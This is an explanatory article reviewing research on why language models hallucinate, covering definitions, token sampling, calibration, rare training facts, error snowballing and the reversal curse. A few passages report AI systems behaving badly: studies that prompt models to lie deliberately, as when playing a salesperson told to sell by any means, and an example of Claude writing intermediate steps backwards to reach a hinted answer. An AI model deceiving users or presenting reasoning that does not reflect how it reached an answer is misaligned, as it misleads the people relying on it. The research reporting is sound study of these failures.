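# Why Language Models Hallucinate: Text-Pattern Generation, Training Data and Misunderstood Questions

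## What a hallucination is and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain false information, such as a book that doesn't exist, a court ruling that was never made, or a wrong date. These errors are usually called hallucinations, though some researchers reject the word because it likens a program to a mind.

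*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a small example. In May 2025 the researchers, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM," so the model was supposed to give a date only if it knew the answer. They tried three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Even without knowing his birthday, a reader could tell that at least two were wrong, because the dates were all different.

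Longer answers can go wrong in more places. When the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard, and Meta's Llama to 2007 at MIT. None had the right title or year.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Obvious errors don't count because they aren't plausible. For example, Kalai and colleagues include the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?" among their sample errors, but it leaves nobody with a false belief. A detective story written on request doesn't count either, because the model doesn't present it as fact.

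A deliberate falsehood is harder to distinguish from a hallucination, because the two may be worded identically. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts an answer as a lie only when the model has the true answer and gives a false one because something in its instructions favours it. The study produced such cases by telling a model outright to mislead, or by casting it as a salesperson who must sell a product by any means. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, in which deception is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false". Whether a program can consider or intend anything is debatable, but a rough practical test is whether the same model gives the true answer once the incentive to mislead is gone. Nothing in the birthday prompt favoured a wrong date over the right one.

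Software agents, which act on a computer as well as write, can make another kind of mistake. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports that it is clicking "Submit", it hallucinates, because the page has no such button. If it reads the page correctly but clicks the wrong button, it makes a planning error instead.

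Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, which includes the question and any text supplied with it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and a model's summary that places it in Rome. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the document. An extrinsic hallucination goes beyond the prompt, as when the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, and a reader needs another source to catch it. The three birthdays are extrinsic hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues produced an intrinsic one by asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which can be answered from the question alone. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3.

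Definitions of hallucination vary, especially on what an extrinsic hallucination must contradict. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers began using the term for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors in general.

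Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, resist that last step. They measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treat truth about the world as a separate matter, which they call factuality. Two of their examples show the effect:

- A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers, late in 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is out of date, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination.
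- A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. That is true of the world, and it is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

On the broader definition given above, the Tokyo answer does count: it is false, and the model presents it as fact.

Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions of hallucination. They argue that calling a statement a hallucination assumes a reference (such as a document, the world or a web page), a view of what the model could see of it, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference and rule. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that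 he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is correct about the real world but counts as wrong if the passage is the reference.

They also want to narrow the term. They reserve it for a wrong internal picture of the world and exclude "incentive errors", in which a model has some measure of its own uncertainty but training has taught it to sound confident anyway. This conflicts with their own formal definition, under which the three birthdays are hallucinations whatever produced them. It would also settle a dispute about causes by definition, because one leading explanation of hallucination is that training rewards confident guesses. The broader definition leaves that dispute open, but it has a drawback. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a test measures, so two published hallucination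 rates may not be rates of the same thing.

### From prompt to answer

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned".

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. DEEPSEEK, for instance, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model receives four tokens rather than eight separate letters.

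The model runs the list of tokens through a long series of calculations using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The result is a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary that it comes next. The vocabulary typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. For the sentence above, "right" might get 60%, "around" 25% and "back" 10%, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 5%.

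Next the software picks one token, a step called sampling. It could always take the most probable token, but most chatbots pick with some randomness, so with these numbers "right" would come up about six times in ten. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

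The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the upright bar means "given". If "right" has a probability of 0.6 and a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after it, the ending "right." has a probability of 0.3.

The birthday prompt goes through the same cycle. After the words "just respond with DD-MM", the model assigns some probability to tokens that could begin a date and some to tokens such as "I", which could begin "I don't know". Because the model samples again on each attempt, it can return three different dates for the same question.

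Newer systems add to this cycle. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer, and they also generate these token by token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK by spelling the word out letter by letter, and arrived at one. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search for documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers. The token probabilities then depend on those documents too.

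### Where the probabilities come from

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous quantity of text. The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly. The penalty for error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so it rises as that probability falls, from about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 to about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

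The result is a base model, which continues text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, from another model used in place of those people, or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

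Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research paper, sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. DeepSeek-V3 could have abstained when asked about the birthday, but it produced errors instead. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would also be useless.

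To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some measure of how likely its answer is to be right. That measure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities the model gives its answers match how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Similarly, if a calibrated model gives each of a thousand answers a 70% probability of being right, about 700 of them are right.

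Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration also doesn't show in the wording of an answer. A model could give 15 June a probability of one in 365 and still print "15-06" with no sign of doubt, because the sampling step outputs the token without its probability.

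### The usual explanation and its rival

The explanation the public usually hears for why chatbots make things up has three parts. The model predicts likely words from patterns in text, so its answers sound right whether or not they are. Its training data are incomplete, and in places wrong or biased, so it invents material to fill the gaps and repeats the errors. It also sometimes misunderstands the question, especially a vague or complicated one.

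All three parts appear in TechRadar's *The surprising reason ChatGPT and other AI tools make things up*, written for general readers, and in *AI accuracy*, an undated web page. Shorter explanations often keep only the first part. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) begins with next-word prediction and adds that companies build their models to try to satisfy users.

Another explanation emphasizes incentives. Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". They compare a model to a student who guesses in an exam because a guess might earn marks when a blank would earn none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, develops the argument further and proposes that tests should openly state the penalty for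 a wrong answer. Like the usual explanation, theirs traces the first hallucinations to pretraining on next-word prediction and accepts that false statements in the data can cause more. The two explanations differ on why hallucinations survive post-training and what would remove them.

Two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether better data would end the problem. If gaps and errors in the training data are the main cause, training on complete and correct text should nearly eliminate hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues hold that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. The second is whether models can detect when they do not know an answer. If they cannot, they are unable to follow a request to answer only "if you know". If they can, at least in part, then DeepSeek-V3 may have had some usable sign that its three dates were guesses,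 and the fault lies in whatever part of its training led it to give them anyway.

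## The first explanation: the model generates likely text

The text used in pretraining has no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues point out in their plain-language account that the model gets only examples of fluent language. The training penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the next token, so a true sentence in an encyclopedia and a false one in a novel are scored the same way. Pretraining therefore teaches the model what text looks like, and teaches it what is true only to the extent that true statements are easier to predict than false ones.

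True statements are often easier to predict than false ones. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents give it. The first explanation is strongest for facts that few or no documents give.

### Patterns and arbitrary facts

Models that invent birthdays rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. Spelling and brackets follow patterns, which a model can learn from millions of sentences and apply to new ones. It can't work out a person's birthday this way, because other people's birthdays don't help predict it.

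Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting photographs. A program can learn to label new photos reliably from millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog". If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, even an advanced program would fail on new photos, because a pet's appearance doesn't reveal its birthday. Labeling the training text as true or false would therefore not prevent every error.

Many statements combine predictable patterns with arbitrary details. For example, ChatGPT invented the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" for Kalai's dissertation. The subject and academic style follow patterns and suit a computer scientist, but the exact wording of the real title is arbitrary, and the model got it wrong.

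Suppose a model has learned how people write birthdays but has no information about one person's. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible dates. If the model gives each the same probability, 1/365 or about 0.27%, its penalty is −ln(1/365), or about 5.9, whichever date is right. If it instead puts half its probability on 15 June and spreads the rest evenly, the penalty falls to 0.7 for the one person in 365 born on that day but rises to 6.6 for everyone else, which raises the average to about 6.6. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards an even spread, and a specific date produced from that spread is almost always false.

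If the model then answers with a date, the software has to pick one of the 365. It will be wrong 364 times in 365, and three attempts will all be wrong about 99% of the time. The true date and the false ones have the same format and, in this example, the same probability, so a reader can't tell from either whether the answer is true.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

If models learn what is probable, they should also make more mistakes when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this prediction on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, using 11 tasks. (Autoregression is the technical term for generating each token from the ones before it.)

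In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, taken from news reports, and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its accuracy in reversing a list of words was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for likely answers and 2% for unlikely ones.

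The researchers also changed single words in ordinary sentences before encoding them. In one message, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", which GPT-4 decoded as "were changed for security reasons". On such messages, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. With a less common cipher, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. These are intrinsic hallucinations, because the encoded text in the prompt contradicts them.

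McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common that answer is as text in general. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the second should make no difference. But a model's estimate of fit is imprecise. If it rates "chanted" as fitting four times better than "changed", but "changed" is a hundred times more common in such a sentence, then "changed" comes out 25 times more likely. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) applies the same reasoning in a test whose cipher texts contain no meaningful evidence for any particular shift, so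 a model's answers reveal its biases.

Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the most common letter shifts online, which are 1, 3 and 13 places, but under 3% for every other shift. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13, but it is over a hundred times rarer.

The researchers chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. They also asked for answers without working. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers substantially, but it was still right more often when the correct answer was likely text.

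Reasoning models, which write out such steps routinely, have narrowed the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the tasks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. Even when it was equally accurate on both versions, it sometimes used more tokens on the rare one. For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for second letters, which people rarely use.

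Later evidence is less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that models, including GPT-4o, handled ciphers better when the hidden text was English rather than nonsense words. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that giving models a written strategy for each task helped most with rare shifts and also improved some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its lowest effort setting. None of these results come from the strongest models of late 2026. Any model that can run a few lines of code can also decode every shift exactly.

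### How one false statement leads to another

The order in which a model writes can also produce falsehoods. An early mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes later statements that agree with the mistake more likely. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this snowballing and tested it on GPT-4 and on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

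- Is this number prime?
- Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college?
- Does this list of flights connect these two cities?

GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98%. Theoretical work suggests that a model cannot solve problems like the first and third in the calculation behind a single token, at least when the numbers or lists are large enough. It therefore commits itself before it has done the work. GPT-4 answered 83% of the questions wrongly and ChatGPT 60%, and both justified their wrong answers. GPT-4, for instance, stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9685.)

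The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new conversation, for example whether the number was divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. A simple lack of knowledge can't explain those errors. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) reused these questions in *HALoGEN*, a set of hallucination tests, and also found that the correct information about the senators' education was often in the pretraining text.

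The design may exaggerate the effect. Every number was prime, and the right answer to every senator and flight question was no, so a model that tended to give the same answer could score very badly without being as incapable as its score suggests. The right answer to many of the follow-up questions was also no, so a model that generally tended to say no would appear to recognize its errors.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut wrong answers to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that answering too early caused most of the errors. Some snowballing still occurred, since about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved a false claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately.

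Newer experiments plant errors in a conversation and measure what the model does next. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open models hard multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers, either as the user's suggestions or as the model's own earlier replies. Over 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

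*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. They edited the models' earlier replies to control how many were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurately ordinary models updated the total at the hundredth step. Larger models had the same weakness, but the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to simply continue the text before it. Another possible reason is that these models' earlier reasoning is not in their input, so they work out each step afresh.

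Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models handle the same error in two places. In one version the user makes the mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and in the other it appears in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error ÷ accuracy after user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 ordinary models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

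Post-training appears to be part of the cause. The example answers used to train ordinary assistants rarely show someone noticing and fixing a mistake. When Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that did include corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Different training can therefore greatly reduce snowballing, even though the model still predicts tokens. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, however, so it is weak evidence of how often snowballing happens in use. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring errors as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, perhaps because their follow-up questions singled out the false claim.

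Other work on reasoning models is less encouraging. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which a model reviewed an early false claim and reinforced it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 clearly changed course in only about 1% to 5% of its chains of thought, and that its accuracy was usually lower when it did. This doesn't show that changing course lowers accuracy, because the model may do it more often on harder problems.

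The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on some tests requiring step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the study classes as pattern matching, ordinary models did better, answering 58% of questions correctly against 54% for reasoning models. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked in 58 sources for evidence that training for reasoning makes models less factual, as some people worry, and found no comparison under matched conditions that established this.

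Errors also build up over longer, more realistic conversations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding to several leading models, and had another model ask follow-up questions. False or unsupported claims became more common in later turns as earlier errors carried forward. Reasoning reduced these claims, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate, at about 30% of the claims checked. The test deliberately uses obscure subjects and counts a claim as a hallucination if its cited source does not support it, so everyday rates should be lower.

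### What randomness adds

Software usually picks tokens with some randomness, but this alone does not explain hallucinations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "right" from 60% to about 83%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

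Randomness does add errors. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives its preferred answer a probability of 90% on each of a set of yes-or-no questions. If the software always picks that answer, it will be wrong 10% of the time. If it samples, it will pick the other answer 10% of the time, and the error rate rises to 18%. It is right 82% of the time because the preferred answer is both picked and correct 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and the other answer is both picked and correct 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

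Sampling does not affect accuracy on the unknown birthday, because every date is equally likely to be wrong. Without the randomness, the model would repeat the same wrong date, and a user who asked three times would not see the differing answers that suggest it is guessing.

Experiments support this. McCoy and colleagues found the errors described above even at a temperature of zero. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's error rate was 83% at temperatures of zero and 0.6, and 82% at 0.9. Answers may vary slightly between runs even at zero, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes to technical details such as how servers group requests and how chips carry out calculations.

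### Is it "just autocomplete"?

Modern language models use the whole prompt to predict the next word, though people often shorten the first explanation to the claim that a model is "just autocomplete". That phrase suggests a program that picks a common next word based on the last few, which is much like how language models of the 1980s and 1990s worked. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It makes the same prediction for "She lost it and was completely out of" as for the same sentence beginning with "He", because the last two words are identical. One sentence should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so across the two the model must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models don't have this problem because the prompt includes the "She" or "He".

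They can also prepare for words well ahead of the next one. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity while it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found activity representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write that line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

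They altered this activity to test whether it mattered. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The planned word therefore helped shape the words leading up to it. The evidence comes from one model and short prompts. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only part of the model's computation and may introduce distortions.

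A model that plans ahead can still produce falsehoods, since it can plan towards a plausible ending as easily as a true one. In another of Anthropic's examples, researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer.

Kalai and colleagues object to "just autocomplete" on different grounds. They argue that, statistically, it matters no more that models produce one word at a time than that people speak one word at a time. In their analysis, errors arise because pretraining fits the model to the overall distribution of language. A system that produced whole answers at once would have the same difficulty with an unknown birthday if it learned from the same text in the same way. McCoy and colleagues similarly concede that they would expect any system that models the distribution of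 text to favour probable answers.

The objection ignores computation, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and snowballing depends on it. A model that must write "Yes" or "No" before working out whether a number is prime is less likely to be right than one that works it out first, even if both learned from the same text. Word-by-word output therefore helps explain why GPT-4 invented factors for prime numbers, but not why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays.

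The first explanation is stronger when it focuses on what the model learned to imitate. A model that learned from fluent text has little basis for choosing among equally plausible arbitrary facts, and it can favour a familiar answer when the right one is unusual. But the same process gives Einstein's birthday correctly, so saying that a model "predicts likely words" doesn't explain why one answer is true and another false.

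This explanation also doesn't account for why the model gives a date at all, since "I don't know" is fluent English too. If the model in the birthday example gave that reply a probability of 90%, it would state a false date only about one time in ten. How probable the reply is depends on what the model's training text contained and on what post-training rewarded.

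## The second explanation: the training data are incomplete, wrong or biased

The second explanation is that language models give false answers because their training text omits many facts, contains false statements, and covers some languages, places and subjects far more thoroughly than others.

Most studies of this explanation compare how often a fact appears in the training text with how often a model gets it right. The two could be correlated for another reason, for instance if questions about rare facts are also harder. A few studies change the text and train a model on the changed version, which is a much better test of whether the data caused the error.

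### Missing and rare facts

Some facts appear in no training document. Most people's birthdays are private, and text written before a model's training cutoff, the date on which its training text ends, cannot report later events. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model with a 2023 cutoff "will confidently hallucinate answers about 2025 events". That claim is not a measured rate, and a cutoff guarantees only that the newer facts were missing from training, not that the model will hallucinate. Older text can still supply a plausible answer, as it did for the model that named Tokyo as the latest Olympic host.

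Rare facts are easier to study, because researchers can count the documents that contain them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for two large sets of factual questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, their software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. It searched 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of the open model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one of the question sets, TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did.

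These counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. They also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. People given the background text did best on those questions, which is evidence against that idea, although finding an answer in a text is a different task from recalling it.

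Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, and another on the same collection after deleting every matched document for a sample of questions. The deletion removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matched documents, while both models did badly on questions that had had few. The documents themselves therefore contributed to the right answers. The experiment measured accuracy in a format that required an answer every time, so it doesn't show how often a model would hallucinate if it could abstain.

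*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) made the counting more precise by labelling the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". It then trained 12 small models on Wikipedia. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer tracked accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of how well known something is. The models answered about 7% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

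Frequency only partly explained which facts a model knew. Gottesman and colleagues followed one model most closely. As training went on, it learned some facts that had appeared in ten passages or fewer and forgot some that had appeared in more than a thousand. For common facts, it also did better when the text used full names rather than phrases such as "the 47th president". These are correlations, and the largest model had only a billion parameters, but they are more reliable than similar figures for commercial models because the training text is public.

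Invented references show what a model may produce when its training text says little about a topic. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked the results against library databases. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 of the models, the researchers fitted this formula:

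quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Quality is a score from 0 to 1 that combines whether a reference is genuine and whether it is relevant. P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of about 0.58 for climate change and 0.15 for rural school dropout. Size doesn't remove the difference between topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

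The weakest models used common names and titles when they lacked the right ones. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B gave a reference with a first author called Smith on each of the 24 topics.

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality. As Smith and colleagues point out, this is again a correlation, because the number of published works is only a stand-in for what the training text contained. One member of the team co-founded the checking service, but the others tested it against human reviewers and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises a theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text. The theorem expresses the link between rarity and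 hallucination mathematically.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from recall by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue. They also asked a direct question after the same passage. A fact counted as stored if the model got either task right more than half the time. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage. The model had to get each one right more than half the time.

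By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning steps, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Reasoning reduced that share to 11% or 12%.

Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. When a leading model seems not to know a fact, it may therefore often have stored the fact but produce it only when the prompt resembles the original text.

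The original passage could also help a model guess a fact it had never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training, so the result is weak evidence about private birthdays or obscure dissertations. It also doesn't hold for small models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest.

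The order of words in the training text can also make a fact hard to recall. Because a model learns to predict the next token, the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains it to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. Some examples gave the description before the name, such as one stating that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. For these facts, the model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, it was right 50% of the time when asked for the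 description and 0% of the time when asked for the name. In the latter case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Because the researchers invented the facts and controlled the text, this is strong evidence that a model can fail to recall a fact in its training data when asked about it in reverse. But GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

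Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts about 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text put the parent first or the celebrity first. GPT-4 may also have learned in post-training to withhold personal information, although base models from Meta showed the same gap.

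Other training methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. They argue that collecting more ordinary text would not be enough, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

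By 2026 the gap was smaller but remained. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning cut that difference from 9 points to 2. When the models chose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. This need not conflict with the GPT-3 result, because the invented facts appeared in only one order, whereas a fact on Wikipedia may also appear elsewhere in the reverse order.

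### Adding facts after pretraining

Developers can try to reduce hallucinations by fine-tuning a model on facts its training data lacked, but this can damage its answers about facts the data already included.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

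The model learned the unknown facts slowly. As it learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a fraction of the fine-tuning set. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both.

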